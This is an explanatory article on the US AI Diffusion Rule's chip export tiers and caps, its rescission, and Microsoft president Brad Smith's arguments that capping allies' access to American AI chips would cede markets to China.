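# Microsoft's Brad Smith on the AI Diffusion Rule and chip export policy

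## What the AI Diffusion Rule did, and how Microsoft first responded

The AI Diffusion Rule was a US Commerce Department regulation that limited how many advanced AI chips companies could send to most of the world's countries. The Biden administration announced it on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, and the Trump administration dropped it that May, before any company had to comply. Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, was one of its critics. He is also on the board of CSIS, a Washington think tank, according to Navin Girishankar, the host of its *The Golden Opportunity for American AI featuring Brad Smith*.

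The rule affected Microsoft mainly as a buyer of chips. Microsoft is a cloud provider that installs AI chips in its own datacenters in many countries and rents out the computing power. Sending a chip to a Microsoft datacenter in Warsaw counts as an export even though Microsoft still owns the chip, and US law also covers chips made abroad with American technology. An export rule that might lose a chipmaker a sale might therefore stop a cloud provider from building in a country at all.

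### Tiers and caps

The United States began controlling exports of AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department extended the controls to more groups of countries, including the Gulf states, and to companies anywhere whose parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Those controls applied to a limited set of buyers, for whom even small quantities mattered. The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), covered large quantities going to any country. The bureau, which runs export controls within Commerce, required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions that were generous for some countries and narrow for others.

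The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies: Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and ten members of the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Companies from these places could keep buying chips for use there without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom tier held Macau and the 22 countries listed in the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The existing near-ban stayed in place for them. Tier Two held everyone else, well over a hundred countries, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The rule split the European Union, putting the other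 17 member states, including Poland and Greece, in Tier Two.

How the rule treated a company depended on its ultimate parent as well as its location. *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, gives the example of Volvo. Most people think of Volvo as Swedish, but it would have counted as Chinese because the Chinese carmaker Geely owns most of it.

Each Tier Two country, regardless of size, got the same allowance of 790 million units of computing power in total for 2025 to 2027. The bureau would presume in favour of granting licences up to that cap, and its policy was to deny them beyond it. A government that gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips could have its cap doubled. The law firm ArentFox Schiff predicted in *The Parting Blow* that giving India the same allocation as the Solomon Islands would create a "compliance nightmare".

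The unit is "total processing performance", or TPP, and the formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip is multiplying. In practice, then, one can take the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet and multiply it by the bit length. Nvidia's H100, a datacenter chip from 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (the figure for "dense" calculations, which is the one that the bureau uses). So:

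989 × 16 ≈ 15,824 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact sheet for the announcement, rounds this to 50,000. The rule's limit for small orders provides an independent check on the conversion. The rule allowed orders of up to 26.9 million TPP without a licence, which the fact sheet gives as roughly 1,700 chips. Dividing 26.9 million by 1,700 gives the same 15,824 TPP per chip.

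The cap limited total computing power rather than the number of chips, so the more powerful the chips, the fewer a country could have bought. As the Institute for Progress explains, the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, so the cap would have allowed about as many H200s as H100s. But Nvidia's newer B200 comes to about 36,000 TPP, and a country that bought only B200s would have reached its limit at about 22,000 chips, which would have been the more realistic number by 2027.

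### What an approved cloud provider could do

The cap of 50,000 chips per country dominated discussion of the rule, but it was not the limit that mattered most to Microsoft, because it covered only chips sold under ordinary licences. Companies that passed a security review could get a standing approval instead, and their chips did not count towards the cap.

Validated End User status came in two versions. A "National Validated End User" could have its headquarters anywhere outside the bottom tier and got an allowance for each country where it held the approval. A "Universal Validated End User", the status designed for companies like Microsoft, had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies. With a single authorisation, it could build datacenters in any country outside the bottom tier if it met the security standards and told the bureau 180 days before chips went to a new site.

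| Route into a Tier Two country | Limit | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | about 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–27 | about 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | about 100,000 |
| National Validated End User | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027, per company and country | about 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
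| Universal Validated End User | 7% of the company's own computing power per country | depends on the company |

The universal status limited where a company could place the AI computing power it owned worldwide. An American company had to keep at least half of that power in the United States. It could place no more than 25% in countries outside the top tier, and no more than 7% in any one of those countries.

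Suppose an American cloud provider owned the equivalent of a million H100s. The rule would have required it to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and allowed it to place at most 250,000 across all Tier Two countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them, such as the UAE. Because these limits were percentages of the company's total, it would have needed about 1.43 million overall before it could put 100,000 in the UAE.

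Percentage limits like these favour whoever already has the most chips, which is presumably part of why SemiAnalysis put "Microsoft regulatory capture" and "Oracle tears" in its headline. The charge has some basis, since a company with a large American base would have had far more room to expand abroad than a smaller rival with big foreign plans. But Fortune (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that Microsoft had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule, alongside Oracle and Nvidia. The rule could still have left Microsoft better off than its competitors.

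### The government's reasons

The bureau gave two main reasons for limiting quantities. One was chip diversion, the resale or smuggling of chips to buyers who are not allowed to have them. The bureau pointed to credible public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they could not import. A country cap limits how many chips can be diverted through any one country. It also gives buyers a reason to seek approved status, which involves security checks, an effect the bureau said it wanted.

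The bureau's other concern, the location of the largest clusters of chips, better explains the shares that applied to approved companies than diversion does. Those companies would already have passed the security review, although the bureau argued that some risk of theft remains even with a vetted company in an allied country.

Training the most capable AI models takes thousands of advanced chips working together for months. The bureau wanted those clusters in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, an aim the White House described more bluntly as "keeping frontier training at home". So the bureau set the allowances for national approved companies at roughly the size of cluster it expected to be 12 months, or one generation, behind the frontier. Under the rule, a company in India could train a good model, but not one as good as the best at the time. For the same reason, the rule restricted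 exports of the weights of unpublished models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. Customers abroad could still use these models over the internet without new restrictions.

Smith could also have agreed with much of both documents. The White House said the goal was that "the world's AI runs on American rails." The bureau accepted that American developers might need large clusters overseas to keep their lead, and that keeping it was a matter of national security. Both sides wanted American technology in foreign datacenters, but they disagreed about whether Washington should set a numerical limit.

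### Microsoft's reaction in January and February 2025

Smith had published a long post on AI policy on 3 January 2025, ten days before the rule's announcement, so it was not a response to the published rule. The post argued, among other things, that the United States should compete with China by getting American AI adopted abroad.

Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said that it threatened growth worldwide. The company's statement, issued a week before Trump's second term began, also credited his first administration with laying the foundation for American strength in AI. Such public criticism was unusual for Nvidia. According to Fortune (2025), the company often left its lobbying to trade associations, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had declined to criticise another set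 of Biden export controls only a month earlier.

Smith's first statement was very different from Finkle's and emphasized Microsoft's ability to comply. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Biden Administration Adopts Rules* (2025), which includes both statements, reports that Smith expected Microsoft to satisfy all of the rule's security requirements and still supply the customers and countries that depended on its technology. Smith neither praised the rule nor objected to it in that sentence, and he did not mention the caps. The statement reassured Tier Two customers that Microsoft expected to qualify for approved status and keep serving them.

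Microsoft publicly attacked the rule on 27 February, more than six weeks later. In Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Smith asked the new administration to abolish the quantitative caps and keep the qualitative standards on security and use. GeekWire listed Poland, India, Israel and the UAE, where Microsoft and its competitors have major datacenters, among the countries Smith named as examples. GZERO Media's *Did Biden's chip rules go too far* noted that Nvidia had objected immediately, while Microsoft "waited until now".

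Microsoft's two statements are consistent. In January Smith said the company could meet the security standards, and in February he still wanted them. The open opposition to the caps was new in February, although Microsoft had already opposed them privately if the report of earlier lobbying is right. The most likely reason for the delay is that the administration in mid-January had just overruled Microsoft, while the new one in late February might listen. This is a guess based on the dates and the title of the post.

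### Rescission, and the rules since

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to start complying. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. It also promised a formal notice of rescission and, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a replacement later. The caps therefore never stopped a shipment, and their effects on Microsoft's business and chip smuggling were never observed.

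The rule's text stayed in the federal regulations after the announcement. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) shows that the list of 18 allies was still there at the end of July 2025. A January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended a paragraph that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. Lawyers were still writing about a policy of "non-enforcement" in June 2026, which suggests that the promised replacement had not been issued.

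In practice, the former Tier Two countries are in late 2026 close to where they were before January 2025, with no country caps or company shares. The older licence requirement for certain groups of countries still applies to the UAE and Saudi Arabia but not to Poland, India or Israel. The other remaining control depends on the buyer. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the bureau confirmed in its June 2026 guidance that a company with a parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country needs a licence for advanced chips wherever it operates, which includes a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Warsaw.

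The January 2026 rule loosened policy on China in one respect, replacing near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review, under conditions, for chips of up to about the H200's class. The administration has also moved to promote AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose complete packages of AI technology for particular countries, and Commerce asked for comments on it that October in a Federal Register (2025) notice. Every proposal must still comply with export controls, according to a summary by PolicyRisk (2025).

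Smith welcomed the direction, and in July 2025 Export Compliance Daily's *Microsoft President Hopes US Builds on AI Chip Deal With UAE* (2025) reported that he hoped Washington would build on its chip agreement with the Emirates. A year later, his complaint had shifted from caps to unpredictability. He said in Fortune (2026) that officials had used an export control to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its model Fable in the US and abroad, and that foreign customers would not buy American services without "certainty of supply".

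## Smith's case against caps on allies

Smith's case already focused on certainty of supply in February 2025. In the Microsoft post of 27 February, he argued that the caps would hurt the United States by driving away its customers. If Washington limits how much computing power American companies can install in a country, customers there can't be sure they will be able to buy what they need later, so they look for another supplier. Smith thought it "obvious" that they would turn to China.

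Smith named nine countries that the rule had put in Tier Two: Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the UAE and Saudi Arabia. He called them American friends and said that Microsoft and many other American companies had significant datacenter operations there. Poland and Greece are NATO members, whereas the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed licences for advanced chips even before the rule, so a good argument for trusting Poland with unlimited chips may not apply to the UAE.

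### From a cap to a lost customer

The rule's text supports Smith's point that supply was uncertain, arguably better than his post does. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the country caps ran only to 2027, after which the bureau would review them every year. Even an approved cloud provider could face extra conditions when it entered a new country, and could lose permission to operate there if the US or the host government ended an agreement between them. A bank in Warsaw choosing a cloud provider for the next decade would have had good reason to ask about these risks.

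The evidence that customers were losing confidence is weaker. Smith wrote that customers in Tier Two countries "now worry" about supply, but he named none. Some governments did complain, and Export Compliance Daily reported that several EU member states found the rule too restrictive. But the week before his post, Smith was in Warsaw to announce a $700 million datacenter expansion with Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk. The rule did not deter Microsoft or Poland, although they may have expected Trump to change it.

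Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made nearly the same argument within hours of Smith. In Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs*, Jassy warned that American companies would lose business and relationships to "other countries, who can provide those chips", without saying which countries. Smith's version depends on China having enough good chips to sell. In his post, he supports this with an analogy to 5G telecoms equipment but gives no figures on chips.

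Smith also did not mention that many customers could have used datacenters in another country. The rule did not stop a Polish company, for example, from running AI models in an American-owned datacenter in Germany. Smith would presumably object to the latency, the delay as data travels back and forth, since he wrote that local customers need infrastructure nearby. That objection is weak for Poland, which borders Germany, but stronger for India, which is far from any top-tier country. Foreign datacenters would not suit customers in either country that want their data to stay at home.

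### Exports, generators and Microsoft's own interest

Smith was writing for an administration preoccupied with the trade deficit, and much of the post is about exports. Microsoft would spend $80 billion that year on AI infrastructure, more than half of it in the United States. Smith argued that the company could keep investing at that rate, including at home, only if it could also sell its services abroad, which requires datacenters abroad. Those datacenters need American goods besides chips. The Polish expansion, for example, would use large electrical generators made in Indiana. In the CSIS interview in July, he said generators were also made in Minnesota and explained that they provide backup power if the grid fails.

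Smith's argument that the caps would reduce exports is plausible, but he gave no value for the generators and no estimate of the lost exports. Poland is also an odd example. The $700 million is less than 1% of $80 billion, while the rule would have let an approved Microsoft put 7% of its computing power in Poland. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but the gap is wide enough that the company limit would almost certainly not have stopped this project. The caps would have mattered more to a Polish company that wanted to own a large cluster.

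Microsoft had an obvious commercial interest in the caps. Bloomberg noted that Microsoft was running or building datacenters in several of the capped countries, including the UAE, and that it and Amazon were among Nvidia's biggest customers. Smith could still be right, but his company sells to the foreign customers whose views he described, and he offered no evidence of those views that an outsider could check.

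### What Smith wanted to keep

Smith wanted to keep the rule's qualitative standards, under which advanced chips would go to certified, secure datacenters whose operators had to prevent diversion and stop adversaries from using their AI services. He also wanted the Commerce Department to have more resources to approve companies faster and enforce the rules. But he wanted to drop the quantitative caps and the second tier, and to simplify the rule, which took up 41 pages of the Federal Register.

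According to the text in AGORA, an approved company's datacenters had to meet the security requirements associated with FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The company had to account for its chips twice a year and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. It also had to prevent anyone from using the chips for censorship, for unlawful surveillance, or for the military and intelligence services of embargoed countries. Microsoft already sells cloud services to the US government at the FedRAMP High level, so it could support these standards at less cost than most of its competitors.

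Keeping the standards while abolishing the second tier would have been difficult. The strict standards were conditions of approved status, which companies based in the top tier did not need for chips they used there. If Washington had simply promoted Poland and India to the top tier, it would have removed most of the standards for local buyers along with the caps. Smith's proposal needed a new rule that applied the same security standards in every friendly country, and he did not say how that rule would work.

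### The nuclear model and G42

In July 2025, Smith told CSIS that the United States should treat AI chips the way it treats civil nuclear technology. American companies can export reactors and fuel only to countries that have signed a "123 agreement", named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Smith said these agreements cover more than 50 nations and ensure that nobody uses the technology to build bombs or diverts the material to another country. He proposed similar controls for AI: trusted datacenters, American companies working with local partners, and a way for those partners to qualify for chips themselves.

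Smith said this model was the basis for much of Microsoft's arrangement with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and received a board seat, which Smith holds. According to Microsoft's November 2025 account of its UAE investments, the accompanying agreement binds both companies to meet or exceed US standards on physical security and cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and checks on who their customers are. The companies consulted the US and UAE governments and members of Congress while drafting it.

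The two companies called their contract an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", a strange name for a deal between companies. A 123 agreement is between governments, and Congress reviews it before it takes effect. The deal the Trump administration made with the UAE in May 2025 is closer to a 123 agreement. According to Export Compliance Daily, the UAE committed in that deal to align its national security regulations with those of the United States, including protections against diversion.

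Smith's opponents could also use the nuclear comparison to argue for limiting the size of AI clusters in the UAE. In its 123 agreement, from 2009, the UAE agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, however well it might guard the facilities. The agreement therefore limits what a trusted partner may build.

G42's history gives them a reason to want such a limit. In December 2023 the company promised to cut ties with its Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the partnership with Microsoft a "positive development" because it had pushed out the Chinese company Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). This is probably the best evidence for Smith's approach, since a foreign company gave up Chinese suppliers for American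 ones. But the UAE needed American licences to get the chips, so the threat of refusal probably helped persuade G42 to switch.

In October 2025 the Financial Times, as summarised by Middle East Eye, reported a more serious allegation: US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, identified the missiles as mainly the PL-15 and PL-17. The allegation shows how much Microsoft's agreement with G42 depends on G42 having changed, but not that the agreement failed, because the alleged transfer took place before G42's promise and Microsoft's investment. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee were still sceptical, writing that G42 had "allegedly committed" to divest from China.

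G42's record matters less for chips that Microsoft keeps in its own datacenters. Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE* (2025) reported that the licences Microsoft had obtained by November 2025 were for its own datacenters in the UAE. G42 was still waiting for its own licences.

### Would the caps have constrained Microsoft in the UAE?

In November 2025, Microsoft said that licences from the Biden administration had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025, the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, as newer GB300s. Together the licences cover the equivalent of 81,900 A100s, a figure that can be compared with the limits Smith had attacked.

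The A100 is an older chip that performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In the rule's unit of total processing performance:

312 × 16 = 4,992 TPP per chip

81,900 × 4,992 ≈ 409 million TPP

| Licences for Microsoft in the UAE | A100 equivalents | TPP | In H100s | Share of the 790 million country cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden administration | 21,500 | 107 million | 6,800 | 14% |
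| Trump administration, September 2025 | 60,400 | 302 million | 19,100 | 38% |
| Total | 81,900 | 409 million | 25,800 | 52% |

Microsoft's licences came to about half of the old country cap. The bureau planned to count only chips licensed from 2025 onwards, so only the September approvals, equal to 38% of the cap, would have counted. The main weakness in this calculation is that Microsoft did not explain how it converted GB300s into A100s. But the September chips alone would exceed the cap only if the conversion understated them by a factor of more than 2.6.

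With approved status, Microsoft would have faced the 7% company limit instead of the country cap. For 409 million TPP to exceed that, Microsoft would have to own less than this:

409 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ 5.84 billion TPP, or about 370,000 H100s

Microsoft almost certainly owns far more than 370,000 H100 equivalents. The research group Epoch AI put the world's AI computing power at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, or about 10.7 million, at the end of 2025. If Microsoft had only 370,000, it would own 3.5% of the five companies' total, which is hard to believe of a company spending $80 billion a year.

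Microsoft ran short of computing power in the UAE after the government had dropped the caps. Smith told Semafor that the company had been on the verge of running out before the September approvals (*Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, 2025). "Thank goodness our license applications were approved when they were," he said. The delay came from the older system, under which Commerce decides on each licence individually. Approved status under the AI Diffusion Rule would have spared Microsoft those separate decisions, so the rule Smith opposed might well have made the company's supply in the UAE more certain than the older system did.

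The caps would have been a bigger problem for the UAE's plans. In May 2025, US officials outlined a framework under which hundreds of thousands of advanced chips would go to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Chips beyond the country caps would have had to go through approved companies, and G42's past would have made its approval difficult because the rule required applicants to have no ties to Chinese military end users.

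### India

India is a closer case. In December 2025 Microsoft committed $17.5 billion to the country for 2026 to 2029, its largest investment in Asia, in addition to the $3 billion it had announced in January 2025 and expected to spend by the end of 2026. The plans included a new group of datacenters in Hyderabad that would be Microsoft's largest in India and was due to open in mid-2026.

The announcement gives no number of chips, so only a rough comparison is possible. The new money is about $4.4 billion a year, or 5.5% of the $80 billion Microsoft was spending worldwide in 2025. If half of the earlier $3 billion fell in 2026, India's share that year would be slightly over 7%. The planned spending in the UAE over the same four years is only about 2.5%. These figures overstate India's share of computing power, because the money also pays for training programmes and the running costs of a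 business with more than 22,000 employees. Still, India is the country where Microsoft would have had to take care not to exceed the limit.

Microsoft made the larger commitment, $17.5 billion, seven months after the government dropped the rule. That fits Smith's claim that the company would invest if the government allowed it, but nobody can say how much of that investment the caps would have prevented.

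The 25% limit on all Tier Two countries together might have been tighter than the limit on any single country. Smith told CSIS that the United States probably accounted for 50 to 60% of the large technology companies' spending on datacenters. A company with computing power split that way would reach the 25% limit once somewhat more than half of its foreign capacity was in Tier Two countries. A company expanding quickly in India and the Gulf could reach that share, though the top tier includes Japan, Britain and most of Western Europe's large economies.

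### Why the rule's defenders wanted numbers

The rule's defenders could therefore say that approved providers could still place many chips abroad. SemiAnalysis (2025) wrote that the rule "arguably" streamlined access to chips abroad for Microsoft, Google and Amazon. By Epoch AI's estimates, 7% of the five largest owners' combined chips at the end of 2025 comes to about 750,000 H100 equivalents. If all five had approved status, they could in principle have placed that many in a single Tier Two country. They owned fewer chips when Smith wrote his post, but the allowance would have grown as they bought more.

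But *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, inferred from the rule that the limits were also meant to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and trusted partner countries. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) describes computing power as the lever Washington could use to shape how AI spreads.

Security standards alone would not limit the number of datacenters in the UAE, even if every one met them perfectly. This is a practical concern because, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, companies build where power is cheap, and policing every site is impractical. Smith himself told Semafor that plentiful, inexpensive electricity made the UAE attractive for datacenters. Without caps there, as Smith wanted, the market could move a growing share of the world's AI computing power to the Gulf.

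Smith's best reply rests on a condition of use that his post did not discuss. The rule barred approved companies from training the most advanced closed models outside the top tier without the bureau's permission, though they could still run such models there and adapt them within limits. If Smith's "AI use restrictions" included this ban, his version of the rule would have kept frontier training out of the UAE and India without limiting the number of chips. The disagreement is then about whether a ban on use is enough once the chips are in the country. Approved companies had to have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing their chips, but it is hard to see what procedure would stop a host government that decided to take over a datacenter.

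## The argument that exporting American AI is how to compete with China

Smith's objection to the caps rests on a broader claim that the United States will beat China in AI if more of the world uses American technology. He made this claim in Microsoft's post *The golden opportunity for American AI* (2025), published on 3 January. He repeated parts of the post word for word in his testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, five days before the Commerce Department dropped the rule.

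### From electricity to exports

Smith thinks AI, like electricity, is what economists call a general-purpose technology, meaning that nearly every industry can use it. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI Race*, Smith (2025) argued that the countries that gain most from such technologies are the ones that use them most widely, which are often not the ones that invented them. By his account, the United States overtook Britain in the 1800s because it used electricity and machine tools more widely than any other country.

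That history is a better argument for spreading AI at home than for exporting it. If wide use makes a country richer, a Kenyan company that adopts American AI mainly helps Kenya. The United States also has plenty of room to increase its own use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that 28.3% of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which ranked the country 24th in the world. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that the share rose to 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which moved the country up to 21st.

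Smith bases his argument for exports on network effects, where each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, as happened with the telephone. He expects a country that standardises on China's AI platform to keep relying on it, so he thinks the "fastest first mover" will probably win. He also says foreign customers would strengthen American companies, because their spending on AI applications would fund more datacenters, which would support better models and more applications.

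When Senator Ted Cruz asked who was winning, Smith said the United States had a narrow lead. He said the most important factor would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted. According to the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he said that 18% of the world's people live in China and 4% in the United States, which leaves 78% elsewhere. But these are shares of population, and many of those people can't pay much for AI.

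Smith also gave a security reason that doesn't depend on network effects. In a written answer to Senator Brian Schatz, he warned that the spread of Chinese technology to other countries could undermine cybersecurity and the integrity of information. A Chinese system in a government ministry could do this damage even if the ministry could replace it a year later.

### The Huawei precedent

Smith's main evidence is the history of telecoms equipment. Western companies such as Lucent, Alcatel, Ericsson and Nokia built the early products and defined the international standards. Then Huawei invested in innovation while the Chinese government subsidised its sales, especially in developing countries. Its equipment became the backbone of many national networks. By 2020 the first Trump administration was dealing with the security risks of Huawei's 5G products. Smith told CSIS that Chinese subsidies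 had effectively driven American and European suppliers out of Africa.

This example doesn't fit his conclusion very well, because the Western companies moved first, set the standards, and still lost to a cheaper latecomer. If anything, it suggests that the United States could lose its lead in AI the same way.

Smith told Cruz that the lesson of Huawei was that whoever gets there first is hard to supplant. That is more convincing if "there" means a particular country's network, because removing Huawei's radios is expensive once an operator has put them on its towers. But then suppliers are competing to build first in each country, and a subsidised supplier can win on price.

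### Private money against Chinese subsidies

In January 2025, Smith argued that American companies could outspend China's subsidies. Microsoft intended to invest more than $35 billion in 14 countries within three years. It was also working with BlackRock and the Emirati investment company MGX on a fund that would invest up to another $100 billion in AI infrastructure and its supply chain. Google and Amazon were investing heavily too. Smith thought that China would struggle to match this investment, and that the West had had nothing comparable in telecoms. He therefore thought Washington's main job was to avoid slowing American companies down, and that it didn't need to match Chinese subsidies, except perhaps through development banks and aid in some poorer countries.

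The sums are large, but private investors put their money where customers can pay. Smith made a similar point to CSIS six months later. He said that market forces brought electricity to American cities but left out many farms until the government got involved in the 1930s, and that 43% of people in Africa still have no electricity. He thought American AI would probably need development finance to reach them.

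By January 2026, Smith no longer thought private capital alone would be enough to compete with subsidised Chinese companies, especially in Africa, according to *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) in the Financial Times. He said American companies had better chips and a stronger reputation for trust, but "you always have to compete on price". He wanted development banks or lending facilities to help build datacenters and subsidise their electricity.

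The next month, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Smith said American companies should "worry a little bit" about the subsidies, according to Invezz's *Microsoft's Brad Smith sounds alarm on China's state-backed AI push* (2026). Techstrong.it lists a national AI fund of about $8.4 billion, vouchers for computing power from cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen, and cheap energy. Smith was probably right about the totals, since the fund is only about a tenth of the $80 billion that Microsoft alone was spending in a year. But a subsidy can be much smaller than that and still let a Chinese company undercut an American one in Ethiopia.

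### How hard it is to switch

A company that changes its AI model may only need to send its requests to a different service and check that its software still works, while a mobile operator that changes supplier may have to replace equipment on thousands of towers. Smith told CSIS that AI would spread faster than electricity did because it can use existing power grids and communications networks. Because this infrastructure is already in place, a customer can often switch AI services without building anything.

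Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) that companies would be able to use several models, including open-source ones, and build cheaper versions of powerful models for themselves. Smith's testimony lists DeepSeek, a Chinese company, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral as suppliers of the models that run in datacenters. A customer can therefore run a Chinese model in an American datacenter.

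Leaving a cloud provider is harder. A bank that has moved its records to Microsoft's cloud, trained its staff on it and connected its security systems to it would find leaving slow and expensive, whichever AI model it used. Datacenter operators also have software written for particular chips. Smith's claim about lock-in is therefore more plausible for cloud services and chips than for models.

Senator Andy Kim asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether consumers in a country that builds on American infrastructure will then use American applications. Altman said it probably made that "marginally more likely", which is weak support for a connection on which Smith's argument depends heavily. Altman still wanted other countries to use American technology at every level, because he worried about back doors and corrupted data in systems the United States doesn't trust. He also expected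 companies to increasingly design chips, models and products together, which could make switching harder.

The adoption data offer Smith some support. Microsoft found minimal use of DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea, where established alternatives already met local needs. Quality probably mattered as well as arriving early, so users may switch if a better product appears. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% to 30.7% in the second half of 2025, which Microsoft attributes partly to the models' improved Korean. On South Korea's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

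### Whether China has chips to export

In January 2025, Smith wrote that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to "scarce chips" and promising to build datacenters for them. He gave no examples. At the hearing, Lisa Su, who runs the American chipmaker AMD, argued similarly that customers who struggle to get American technology will take what is available.

Few Chinese AI chips were available. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council and favours stricter controls on China, gave the Senate Banking Committee an estimate by the Institute for Progress in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). The institute estimated that in 2026 Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's advanced B300 chips, and the United States the equivalent of 6.89 million.

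62,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 0.9%

160,000 ÷ 6,890,000 ≈ 2.3%

Feith rounds this to 1–2%. He adds that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950PR, lags behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have complained publicly about shortages, so any chips Huawei exported would leave fewer for Chinese companies that want them.

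These percentages describe one year's production, and China has far more computing power than they suggest. Feith also cites an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, or 13% of the 15 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries through the cloud. They could use all this computing power to serve foreign customers over the internet, or use it at home and free some of Huawei's chips for export.

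Even a small number of exports could matter in some places. In September 2025, Washington approved chips equivalent to 60,400 A100s for Microsoft in the UAE. That is roughly 8,400 B300s, since a B300 is about seven times as fast as an A100 on 16-bit numbers. Even on the low estimate, Huawei's production for 2026 would cover seven orders of that size.

China could therefore equip a few national datacenters where it wanted influence. Smith told Kim that the caps had sent 120 nations the message that they couldn't necessarily count on the United States, but China could not supply most of those nations. It also could not easily replace the hundreds of thousands of advanced chips planned for the Gulf. In 2025 and 2026, a large customer that couldn't get American chips would mostly have had to wait, build less or rent computing power elsewhere.

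Feith nevertheless agrees with Smith about exports to friendly countries. He wants American chip, cloud and model companies to win markets around the world, and argues that selling chips to China would help Chinese companies compete for those markets. He also credits export controls with keeping China's chip production low. If he is right, those controls are part of the reason American companies have so little competition for chip sales in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi.

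### Models that anyone can download

China can export AI without exporting chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model under a licence that lets anyone download, change and build on it. DeepSeek also offers a free chatbot. A developer in Addis Ababa can run the downloaded model on American chips.

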